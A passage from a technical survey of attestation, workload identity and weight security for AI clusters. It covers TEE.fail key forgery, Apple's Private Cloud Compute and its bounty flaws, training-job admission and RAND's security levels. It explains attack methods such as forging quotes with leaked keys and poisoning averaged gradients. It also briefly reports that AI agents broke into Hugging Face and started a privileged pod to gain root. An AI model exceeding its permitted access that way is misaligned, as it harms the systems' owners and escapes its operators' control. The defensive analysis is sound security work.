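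The leaked key can come from any Intel server, including one the attacker bought second-hand. If the cluster's certificate authority accepts every genuine, up-to-date processor, an attacker who has never entered the cluster could use that key to obtain all seven identities. An intruder who has root on one of the cluster's servers but no leaked key gets none of them.

The attacker cannot change the processor identifier in Intel's certificate for the PCK, so every forged report traces back to the chip the key came from. This helps a verifier only if it knows which chips to expect.

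### Borrowed GPU reports

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer's GPU. They attacked dstack, a software kit from Phala Network that runs containers in TDX virtual machines. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed attestation while running without protection.

The researchers did not need to break an NVIDIA key because the GPU's report was genuine. Including a hash of that report in the processor's quote normally ties the two chips together. But an attacker who can forge the quote can include the hash of any GPU's report, so even this stronger form of composite attestation fails once the Intel key leaks.

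If the GPU signed a statement about its host, attackers could not borrow reports as easily. But an attacker who owned a GPU with confidential mode could still connect it to an unprotected computer, because the GPU cannot verify the machine that uses it. The GPU's report therefore isn't an independent second check on the processor.

### The vendors' position and three kinds of owner

Intel replied that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. For the same reason, AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and both companies gave a similar answer to DDRop. Chuang and colleagues report Intel as saying that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. AMD does plan tamper-resistant hardware for some of its adaptive chips, whose logic customers configure.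 According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, the intended markets include defence and financial technology, and samples are expected in the second half of 2027.

How reasonable it is for the vendors to exclude physical attacks depends on who owns the server. A laboratory that runs its models in its own building already controls who opens its machines, and its most likely intruder comes in over the network. The exclusion leaves it with little risk, apart from a dishonest employee, a repair contractor or hardware altered before delivery. But its physical security protects only the attestation keys in its own servers. An attacker could still use a key extracted from a processor elsewhere to forge a report that the laboratory's key service accepts, unless the service checks that the report comes from one of the laboratory's own processors.

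A cloud provider's customer has to rely on the provider's guards and staff, although providers sell confidential machines partly to reduce that reliance. The guards do offer considerable protection. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and argues that installing an interposer there would be hard to hide. A legal order to the provider, or an insider who alters its firmware, would be harder to detect.

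The customer also needs to know that the machine is in such a building. According to the same post, Google's standard TDX quotes contain no signature from Google, so anyone can start Google's published firmware on a server at home and get matching measurements. Microsoft Azure provides a certificate chain that shows a virtual machine runs in Azure. AWS signs the reports of its Nitro enclaves itself, but the enclaves do not encrypt memory, so the customer has to trust AWS completely. The post mentions reports that Google was working on its own way to link machines to its data centres.

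The vendors' exclusion removes the main protection for a network that accepts servers from unknown hosts, because the host has the server for as long as it likes and may profit from an attack. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, a system for the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month, could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

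Targon, which rents out servers from anonymous providers, is vulnerable in the same way. A provider who extracted a PCK could send the key broker a forged quote from the expected network address and receive the disk key. Only a list of approved processors or site inspections could prevent this, and the list would not help if the PCK came from an approved processor.

### Revocation and recovery

The TEE.fail team built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel then updated its revocation lists and asked verifiers to download a copy issued after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November. A verification tool that came with the bot contained an older list and kept accepting the fakes. Any operator who stores the list and rarely refreshes it would also keep accepting them.

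Intel could act because the researchers had published the bot. A thief who used a key sparingly might go unnoticed for a long time, because signing a false quote requires no contact with Intel or with the server the key came from.

Firmware updates work better against software flaws than against these physical attacks. An update gives the processors new attestation keys but does not repair the memory encryption, so an attacker who still has the server can extract the new keys too. An owner who has regained control of an Intel server can run a factory reset, which gives the server a new platform identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one.

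*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel will focus on TDX and improve its attestation, but gives no dates. TDX currently relies on SGX enclaves to sign its quotes, so Intel will presumably have to replace that part of the design. Intel has not announced anything that shows the replacement will resist an interposer.

### Registers of known machines

A verifier can reject most forged reports if it checks the processor's identifier against a register of known processors. *TEE Anchor* describes a version in which the owner of the servers signs a certificate for each chip. The verifier first checks the report as usual, then compares the identifier in the vendor's evidence with the one in the owner's certificate. A report forged with a key stolen from another server fails this comparison. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

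Other registers differ mainly in who can use them. AMD gives cloud providers signing keys that show a report came from their machines, but apparently doesn't offer these keys to owners in general. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign for its Intel machines. *Proof of Cloud* ties a confidential virtual machine to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. This works without a list of processors, but it is exposed to the TPM's own weaknesses, and getting a quote from a hardware TPM adds about half a second.

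A register can also help against diversion, in which an attacker redirects a connection to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes tests by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection, none of which prevented relay attacks. If the verifier accepts only the owner's registered processors, the attacker at least has to divert the connection to one of them.

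The owner has to keep the register current because a server it has sold or lost may still have a valid certificate. The owner can withdraw that certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. However, a register cannot detect an attack on a listed server, and *TEE Anchor* explicitly leaves physical security and the supply chain to the owner.

Software may not reveal that someone has tampered with a listed server. Battering RAM's interposer, for example, passes the start-up checks. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they had to slow the memory down, while theirs runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Operators therefore need to control and record who opens a server, and inspect the memory slots of machines that arrive from a supplier or return from repair.

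### A leaked device key and a leaked workload token

An intruder can copy a Kubernetes token over the network as soon as a pod is compromised, whereas extracting an Intel PCK takes physical access. After the theft, the device key is usually more dangerous:

| | Leaked Kubernetes token | Leaked Intel PCK |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief can claim | To be one workload | To be any software running on the one processor that the certificate identifies |
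| How long it works | Until it expires, often about an hour | Until verifiers reject the key or its firmware version, which may take months or years |
| How the operator stops it | Delete the pod; outside services may accept the token until it expires | Remove the processor from the register, or wait for Intel to revoke the key and for verifiers to refresh their lists |
| Where the damage occurs | Services that accept that workload's token | Every service, in any organisation, that accepts any genuine Intel processor |

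In the example cluster, a stolen token for the training job gives access to one of seven identities. If the operator keeps a register of its 100 servers, a PCK from an outside server gives access to no identities, but a PCK from a registered server gives access to all seven, since the thief can write any service's measurements into a report. The operator can reduce the seven to three by also recording which workloads each server may run.

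After discovering the theft, the operator has to remove that server from the register, which leaves the cluster without 1% of its machines until the server is reset and registered again. Certificates the thief already obtained with forged reports remain valid until they expire or the operator revokes them separately.

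## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: inference requests encrypted to attested nodes

In the systems described so far, whoever runs a cluster or guards a secret decides which servers to trust. Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, gives that decision to the user's device. The device checks the attestation of Apple's servers and encrypts each request so that only servers that pass can read it.

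A messaging service can relay encrypted messages without reading them, but a language model needs the plain text of a request to answer it. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system, therefore describes servers that cannot keep a request or show it to Apple's staff.

### How a node gets its key

Apple's original PCC nodes are servers built around its own chips. Like an iPhone, each contains a Secure Enclave, a security processor that holds keys and does not release them. During manufacture, Apple takes detailed images of the server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare records from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys rooted in that server's Secure Enclave. Users' devices send nothing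 to a node without a valid certificate. Because people inspect the server before Apple certifies its keys, an intruder has less chance of substituting another machine's key than when a server is enrolled over a network.

### A public log of the software

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget a request. Deletion depends on the server's software, so the user's device has to know which software the server is running.

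A PCC node runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. The node's attestation covers all of this code, whereas measured boot with a TPM often stops at the operating system. Apple also left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so its engineers cannot open a session on a node even during an outage.

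Apple records the measurements of every release in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. It also publishes the software, so researchers can check that a program matches its logged measurements and look for code that stores requests. If Apple ran an unlogged version, users' devices would not send it any requests.

The log makes a harmful release discoverable but does not block it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the software, or until an update is available if that is sooner, so a release could handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it.

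### One request

Dittmar and colleagues reconstructed the client's side of the protocol from Apple's documents and the software on iPhones and Macs. Together with Apple's description, their work gives this sequence:

1. The device shows an identity service that it may use PCC and receives a long-lived token. The service uses a blind signature, which lets it sign the token without seeing it, so it cannot recognise the token later.
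2. The device exchanges the long-lived token for a batch of one-time tokens. These messages pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's network address from Apple.
3. The load balancer gives the device a short list of nodes that are likely to be free. It knows which model the request needs but not who is asking.
4. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation, and looks for the node's measurements in the log.
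5. The device encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key to the public key of each node that passed.
6. The device sends the encrypted request through the relay with a one-time token. A gateway checks that token, and one node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token and answers.

The node deletes each request after answering it. It also periodically replaces the memory areas that handled users' data, in case the deletion missed something. The Secure Enclave creates a new random key for the node's data disk at every restart and does not keep the old one, so nobody can read data written before the restart.

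### What one captured node could read

Apple contrasts this design with an ordinary web service, in which every application server holds a password for the whole user database. A break-in at one server exposes every user's data, much as one shared key exposed all seven workloads in the example cluster. A PCC node's key decrypts only requests encrypted to that node, and PCC keeps no store of past requests for an intruder to search.

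Suppose, using invented numbers, that PCC has 1,000 nodes and each device encrypts its request to 40 of them, chosen at random. A captured node could decrypt 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% of all requests, but only if the intruder also got copies of the encrypted traffic. Since only one of the 40 nodes answers each request, the captured node would normally receive 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

More users would be affected over time. Someone who sends 50 requests has a 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87% chance that the captured node could decrypt at least one of them, and about a 5% chance that it receives one. The intruder sees a small sample of all users' requests and can't choose which users are in it.

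An intruder who also controls the load balancer can put the captured node on every list. Apple addresses this by making the selection open to statistical audit. If nodes were chosen uniformly at random, the captured node would appear on about 40 of 1,000 lists, with a standard deviation of about 6, so even 80 appearances would be very suspicious. In practice the balancer favours nodes that are likely to be free, so the expected number is harder to calculate and a small bias is easier to hide.

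| What the intruder controls | Requests the intruder could read | Can the intruder pick a user? |
|---|---|---|
| One node | 0.1% | No |
| One node, plus copies of all encrypted traffic | 4% | No |
| One node and the load balancer | Up to 100%, until an auditor notices | No |
| One node, the load balancer and the relay | Up to 100%, or one person's requests, which an audit is less likely to notice | Yes, by network address |

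The last row shows why Apple does not run the relay itself. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay's operators and warns that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and direct that user's requests to a compromised node. Apple's security guide, as captured in August 2026 by ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, still states the goal that nobody can target particular users without attempting a broad compromise of the system.

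### A flaw in the published software

These percentages apply when an intruder captures nodes one at a time. But nodes of the same type run the same release, so a flaw that an attacker can exploit through an ordinary request exists on all of them. Against such a flaw, encrypting to 40 nodes instead of 1,000 gives no protection.

Apple counts on researchers to find such flaws before attackers do. With *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, it released source code for some components and a virtual research environment that runs the node software, with minor changes, on a Mac. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary permissions on a node.

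Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a serious flaw in darwin-init, the program that installs a node's software at startup. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that darwin-init unpacked some archives without checking the file names inside them, so a name that began with instructions to go up several folders could place a file almost anywhere on the node, with root's permissions. Two checks could have prevented this, but in Apple's published code the function meant to validate the software's configuration was empty, and whoever supplied the configuration could leave out the archive's hash.

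Selmanaj hid his files in an archive with genuine Apple software, because a failed installation would have stopped the node from starting. The files turned on a logging service and sent its output to his own server. According to Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, he could see which application had sent each request, the type of task, and the lengths of the question and answer, but not their text. The altered node and a clean one produced identical attestations because the attestation covered the installed software but not the extra files.

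An attacker would have needed to control the configuration a node loads at startup, which an ordinary user cannot do. Selmanaj worked only in the research environment. Apple has fixed the flaw and paid him $150,000, the maximum it had listed for attacks from a privileged network position. The finding still weakens the case that approved code will behave as approved, because an unmeasured settings file changed where an approved program sent its data.

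### Copyable tokens on the user's side

PCC protects its nodes' keys with hardware, but the tokens that admit users are bearer tokens. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026) describes an attack on macOS 26.0 by researchers at Ohio State University. Malware requests the tokens from the user's keychain, the Mac's password store. If the user clicks "Allow" on the prompt, the malware can send the tokens to another Mac, which can then use PCC as the victim and use up the victim's daily allowance. Apple registered the flaw as CVE-2025-43509 and paid a bounty.

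Dittmar and colleagues likewise moved tokens between Macs, and the service accepted them. The researchers could use a "one-time" token two to five times. Nodes rejected a long-lived token made entirely of zeros but accepted one in which only the signature was zeros, although Apple's published code contains a signature check. Help Net Security also reports that a setting leaves the nodes' token check off by default.

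These flaws let a thief use the service at another user's expense, but none of them reveals anyone's requests to the thief. Binding each token to a key in the Mac's Secure Enclave would prevent the copying, but a key that never changed could also let Apple recognise the same Mac across requests. Dittmar and colleagues found a smaller privacy problem of this kind. The node that handles a request receives enough information to link requests that came from the same long-lived token, so a captured node could group some of a user's requests without knowing the user's name.

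### What outsiders can and cannot verify

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security firm, was based only on Apple's announcement. Dittmar and colleagues examined the software itself and confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the PCC protocol. They also found that the model's answers did not depend on earlier questions, as they would expect if nodes keep no data, though a node could store requests without using them in its answers.

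They also point out that Apple publishes only part of the source code and that nobody outside Apple can rebuild the programs from it. A researcher can confirm that a program matches its entry in the log, but must study the compiled program to find out what it does.

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) tests how much the log entry proves by itself in a newer use of PCC, where nodes turn raw camera data into photographs with certified origins. Husain and Nguyen built a small model of the system with two versions of the image-processing program. Both versions were in the log, passed the client's checks and returned identical pictures for 27 test photographs. But the second version also kept about 48 KB of data from each photograph, enough to reconstruct a 64 × 64-pixel copy almost perfectly.

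The test did not involve Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple keeps such data. They assumed that the dishonest version was already in the log. In the real system, Apple would have to publish that version, and someone who studied it could find the extra code. The experiment therefore shows that the protection from the device's check depends on how well people inspect the published software. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple restrict what programs can store and send, disclose any data the programs retain, and let outsiders verify how they behave.

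### Relying on Apple's certificates

Because the log lists software but not servers, someone who persuaded Apple's certificate authority to certify a key held in ordinary memory could presumably use that key to claim to run any logged release, and users' devices would have no independent way to notice. The outside observer reduces this risk. Apple (2026) also published a report for which the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the company's statement about its controls over PCC provisioning from May 2025 to April 2026. Apple commissioned that examination, and an ordinary user cannot repeat it.

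In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers, with Intel processors in TDX mode, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation also relies on at least two roots of trust from different vendors. A leaked Intel key like those in TEE.fail should therefore not be enough by itself to pass off another machine as a PCC node.

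Apple still approves all the software. It planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview. Husain and Nguyen note the disadvantage that users now have to trust more companies, along with their firmware and supply chains.

### Google's and Meta's services

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in 2025, also connects a user's device to attested servers. Google runs the language models on its own TPUs, in a hardened platform that it considers comparable to a trusted execution environment. The servers attest to one another before they exchange data. For the first release, Google relied mainly on an outside auditor and left wider public verification for later.

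That auditor, NCC Group (2025), assigned ten consultants and 100 person-days to the work. They examined the overall architecture, the encrypted channels and the TPU platform, but not the confidential-computing platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP or the phone apps that use the service. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) quotes an assessment that users will have "a high level of protection from malicious insiders". With PCC, a researcher who doubts such an assessment can download the node software and test it.

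Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes a design closer to Apple's, in which the client checks attestation, a release process makes software changes transparent, and a relay provides anonymous routing. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's service and found an error in its relay protocol that could have revealed users' identities. *OpenPcc (2026)* offers other providers an open design built on commercially available confidential hardware.

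## Training jobs that share one identity across many servers

A captured node in Private Cloud Compute exposes few requests because each node has its own key and serves its own users. An operator cannot divide a training job this way. The job's servers run one program together and exchange results throughout, so each needs most of what the others have.

### One program on 60 servers

Suppose that each of the 60 training servers in the example cluster contains eight GPUs, and that the job runs one process per GPU, or 480 in total. In data-parallel training, each process takes a different portion of the data and calculates a gradient, a list of proposed corrections to the model's weights. The processes then average their gradients:

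g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₄₈₀) ÷ 480

They all apply the same correction before starting the next step, and a server that fails usually holds up the rest.

No process checks whether another's gradient is correct. In a job that averages gradients across 480 processes, an intruder who controls one process can add 480 × d to its gradient to shift the average by d. Training software often caps the size of the averaged gradient, which limits the damage from a single step but does not reveal which process sent the false value.

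When the job starts, its processes usually connect to one designated process, receive a number and exchange the details they need to reach one another. Much of the later traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving that server's processor. The receiving card checks some connection numbers and a 32-bit access key. On an ordinary RDMA network, these travel unencrypted, and the key works for anyone who has a copy, like a bearer token. Operators generally accept this because stronger checks on every message could slow the job, and they assume that only the job's own servers can reach the network.

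### What root on one training server exposes

An intruder with root on a training server gets one of the cluster's seven identities, compared with three on an inference server. But that identity lets the intruder read all of the job's training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model saved as the job runs.

An intruder can also steal the shared credential from any of the 60 servers. If each server had an independent 1% chance of a break-in during the run, the chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%. Real break-ins are not independent, because the servers share software and therefore flaws, as PCC's nodes do.

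The operator could give each server its own identity. The storage service's logs would then show which server made a request, and the operator could revoke that server's access alone. Separate identities do not reduce what an intruder can read unless the permissions differ too. For example, the operator could let each server read only its sixtieth of the data and its own slice of the checkpoint.

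Limiting each server to its own slice of the data and weights would protect most of the training data, but it would protect the weights less well. One common arrangement splits the weights across GPUs to save memory, and during each training step every GPU collects the missing slices from the others, layer by layer. An intruder on one server could copy the whole model as it arrives, without sending any request to the storage service. Narrow permissions also complicate recovery, since a replacement server needs access to the failed server's slice.

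Workload identity still separates the jobs from one another. Root on an inference server does not let an intruder read the training job's checkpoints, or root on a training server let them pose as an inference service. Within the training job, where the servers share one identity, the operator gains more from controlling which nodes may join than from workload identity.

### Admitting a node to the job

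An operator could build such a control by adapting attested key release, with a TPM quote in place of a processor's and a key for the job's traffic in place of the weights key:

1. The scheduler assigns 60 servers to the job and sends the list to an admission service.
2. Each server attests to the service, which also checks that the server is on the list.
3. The service releases the job key to each server that passes.
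4. The servers use the job key to encrypt and authenticate their traffic, and ignore machines that lack it.

Attesting each server before it joins the job keeps out an unknown machine, an inference server that has no reason to join, and a training server with an altered kernel. Like other checks of boot software, it does not stop an intruder who gets root afterwards and uses the job key.

To remove a captured server, the operator has to stop the job, give the remaining servers a new key and restart from a checkpoint. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour, a restart loses up to an hour of work on every server. It loses more if the intruder may have altered gradients, because the operator then has to go back to a checkpoint from before the break-in.

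The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the check from the server to the accelerator. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories on defences against the most capable states. The draft requires accelerators to authenticate one another before they exchange data, using keys that the server's operating system cannot read. Each accelerator must block the host's access to its memory before decrypting incoming data, and must finish encrypting its results before restoring that access. Root access to the server would then not be enough to read the gradients or add a false machine to the job.

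The requirement does not specify a protocol. If each pair of GPUs had its own key, the example job's 480 GPUs would need 480 × 479 ÷ 2 = 114,960 keys. One key for the whole job is simpler, but an attacker who extracted it from a single GPU could read all the job's traffic.

Encryption does not prevent the host from misusing an accelerator through permitted commands. Suppose one approved operation adds two arrays and another exports a result. A hostile host could add the weights to an array of zeros and export the sum, which equals the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and note that current products have no mechanism to stop it. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware verifies the sequence of operations. The alternative is to allow only large, fused operations that someone has checked, individually and in combination.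 This approach wouldn't require help from the chip's manufacturer but could make the software harder to build.

### Network processors

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. An operator can put network rules on the DPU, where root on the server cannot change them. The DPU could drop packets from machines outside the job and encrypt traffic between machines inside it. But many AI servers use separate cards for storage and for traffic between GPUs, so a DPU on the storage network does not filter the gradients that GPUs exchange.

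Beyond Identity, a security company, wants to use DPUs to decide which servers receive credentials. Its *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* is a sales argument for its product Cobalt and includes no measurements, but the problem it starts from is real. Administrators of large GPU clusters often distribute SSH keys, which allow remote logins, and MUNGE keys by hand. MUNGE is a service that lets a program on one node prove to another node which user is running it. All the nodes that use MUNGE share one secret key, which has the same weakness as the static key in the example cluster's crudest arrangement.

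In NVIDIA's design, a BlueField DPU attests the node, and a service then sends the node short-lived credentials. The service stops sending them if a later attestation fails. It also logs each delivery with the attestation result, so after a break-in the operator can look up which credentials the node had received.

Beyond Identity makes a convincing case for automatic credential delivery and a complete inventory, but its security claim is weaker. The company argues that credentials never reach a host that fails attestation, whatever is running on that host. But the protocols it names, DICE and SPDM, normally let a device report on its own firmware. A DPU that attests a server also needs a way to measure the server's software, which the company does not explain. An intruder who breaks in after a successful check still receives the credentials.

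If the log shows that a captured node had the MUNGE key, the operator still has to replace that key on every node that shares it.

### Confidential computing across a rack

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and BlueField-4 DPUs. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to offer this. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the system encrypts every connection between the CPUs and GPUs, including NVLink. A verifier could therefore check a much larger part of a training job as a unit, and someone who tapped a cable inside the rack would see only encrypted data.

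The example job's 480 GPUs would fill six of these racks and two-thirds of a seventh. Each NVLink domain covers only one rack, so the job would have to average its gradients over a separate network between racks. That network needs its own encryption and authentication.

BlueField-4 includes a management system called ASTRA, which StorageReview describes as a single control point for setting up and isolating nodes. According to TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, NVIDIA intends ASTRA to improve isolation between tenants, the customers who share a cluster. This isolation keeps one customer's machines away from another's job but does not protect the servers in a job from one another. A single control point is also an attractive target for attackers, as a SPIRE server is.

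These products are only now reaching customers. NVIDIA presented the platform in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would offer it in the second half of the year. NVIDIA has since said that the platform's seven chips are in full production. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers as adopters, but this does not show that any of them has turned on confidential mode for large training jobs.

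Attestation only reports the system's state, and the TEE.fail attacks forged such reports. GamesBeat also repeats an overstated claim that attestation ensures the system is "tamper-proof".

Besides the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks, Thiergart and colleagues found a gap in Blackwell, NVIDIA's previous generation. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted environment in the CPU, but under the draft, the accelerator should control both. The new platform's trusted environment still includes the CPUs, so this gap probably remains.

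### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, describes what a laboratory would need to protect its models from different kinds of thief. It drew on interviews with 32 experts. Each security level includes all the measures from the levels below it, and the table lists the measures most relevant to hardware, identity and isolation.

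| Level | Attackers it should stop | Hardware | Identity | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust, such as a TPM | Multifactor login and minimal permissions | Access control on the weights |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making moderate or untargeted efforts | An inventory of all network devices | Hardware security keys for staff, and a key management system for encryption keys | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
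| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights and their keys | Device authentication before network access (802.1X), and two people's approval for changes to sensitive code | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, and automatic verification of each device before it joins the network | Random keys of at least 128 bits | Separate systems with a hardware limit on outgoing data |
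| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Formal verification of key components | No means of recovering a lost key | A completely isolated network |

A basic control over which nodes may join a training job appears at SL3, where 802.1X makes a network switch refuse a device that has not authenticated. Device verification comes at SL4, where RAND also asks laboratories to audit the source code of their hardware. RAND singles out network cards and GPUs, which training jobs depend on heavily, as an especially large gap.

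At SL4, confidential computing should run only approved, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. That rule suits an inference service, but a training job also has to export gradients and checkpoints, and researchers change its code often. Thiergart and colleagues address this with "weight enclaves", isolated networks for every system that reads protected weights. All code in an enclave must be tested and signed, and nobody may write code interactively inside it. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run outside the enclave.

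The limit on outgoing data slows even a thief who already has the job's identity. RAND suggests a cap of about 5% of the weights' size per year, though it says the figure needs more research. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB per second, so a thief would need 20 years to send out the whole model. The job couldn't save a checkpoint across that connection, so its servers, network and storage must all be on the same side of the limit. RAND allows for this by letting the protected area be an entire data centre.

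Securing a training job is harder when it spans several sites. Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one facility and prohibit direct network links between enclaves. They acknowledge that these restrictions may make distributed training infeasible, and speculate that sites could exchange gradients once a day on encrypted disks.

A cap on data also does little to protect the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to training methods and other know-how, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation. An intruder on a training server can usually read the code that contains such methods and could send it out over even a slow connection.

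The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, although RAND considered it not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND also judged SL5 unachievable at the time. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national programme to get there, including work on hardware security.

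### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's research systems in some detail, but mostly at the level of people and workloads. The clusters run Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Access rules restrict what each workload may do, and admission policies limit the privileges of containers. Workloads may contact only approved outside addresses. Some riskier tasks run in gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the node's kernel, making it harder for an intruder to get root.

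Employees need approval from several people to access storage that holds model weights, and the permission expires. This limits how many people can use the weights, but a training job reads and writes them without a person involved at each step. Someone has to approve the job's access in advance, and after that the approval protects the weights only as well as the job's credentials are protected.

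In 2024, OpenAI proposed trusted computing for AI accelerators and stronger isolation of networks and tenants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. These were plans, not descriptions of working systems.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces further changes OpenAI made after its models broke into Hugging Face. The company now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write and for software that a model's output could compromise. It redesigned its networks so that one compromised workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back permissions that were always active. These measures reduce the chance that untrusted code reaches a node with a training job's identity,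 and they limit where an intruder can go from there.

Neither post explains how the processes in a training job authenticate one another, or whether a server must pass attestation before it joins. OpenAI also withheld details of how it detects intrusions. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of RAND's levels OpenAI's training clusters meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker added that no laboratory had said so publicly. If the estimate is right, most leading laboratories had not yet reached the level at which RAND expects every device to pass verification before it joins the network.

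## Proposals that tie a workload's identity to attested hardware

A laboratory that verifies every device before it joins the network, as RAND recommends, has evidence about its machines. But a storage service has to decide whether to release model weights to a particular program, which Kubernetes may run on different servers at different times. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to extend the evidence from the hardware to the program.

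### Where the evidence stops

TLS lets two programs check each other's names when they connect. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) point out in an IETF draft, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, that TLS gives neither side any assurance about the integrity of the software and hardware behind the name. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka give the example of an AI agent that presents a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running an altered model on a tampered server.

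Hardware attestation can verify a machine without verifying the workload inside it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, compare their system with Confidential Containers, an open-source project that gives each Kubernetes pod its own confidential virtual machine. They report that the attestation evidence covers the virtual machine's kernel and root file system but not the containers inside, so a verifier cannot confirm which container images and settings the pod uses. Each pod's virtual machine also needs about 2 GB of memory, so a server with 64 GB can hold only about 30 pods.

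### Attesting one pod in a shared virtual machine

Yang and colleagues work for the phone maker OPPO and for Phala Network, which develops dstack. Their system, dstack-capsule, runs a whole Kubernetes node as one confidential virtual machine, which many pods share.

Yang and colleagues split the attestation evidence into a part that stays the same and a part that changes, so that a verifier doesn't need the history of every pod a node has ever admitted. If the node instead extended one of its registers whenever a pod started, the verifier would need that history to explain the register's value, because entries can't be removed when pods stop.

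The first part describes the platform. The usual TDX measurements cover the firmware, kernel and system image. A program called dstack-agent then extends the last register with its own configuration, the node's identifier and the public half of its signing key. Next, the node admits the few system programs that need high privileges, such as storage and network drivers. The cluster's controller then triggers a one-way switch, the "privilege fuse", after which the node refuses any new pod that asks for privileged access to its host, and the agent stops extending the register. On such a node, the agents that broke into Hugging Face could not have started the privileged pod that gave them root.

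The second part describes one pod:

1. A program in the pod contacts the agent through a local socket. It can include data of its own, such as a verifier's nonce and a public key.
2. The agent asks the kernel which process is calling and which pod it belongs to, and ignores anything the caller claims about itself.
3. The agent hashes together the caller's data, the pod's unique identifier, the workload's name and a hash of the pod's specification, the text that tells Kubernetes which images and settings to use.
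4. The agent places the result in the 64-byte field of a TDX quote and returns the quote to the pod, along with the event log and the values it hashed.

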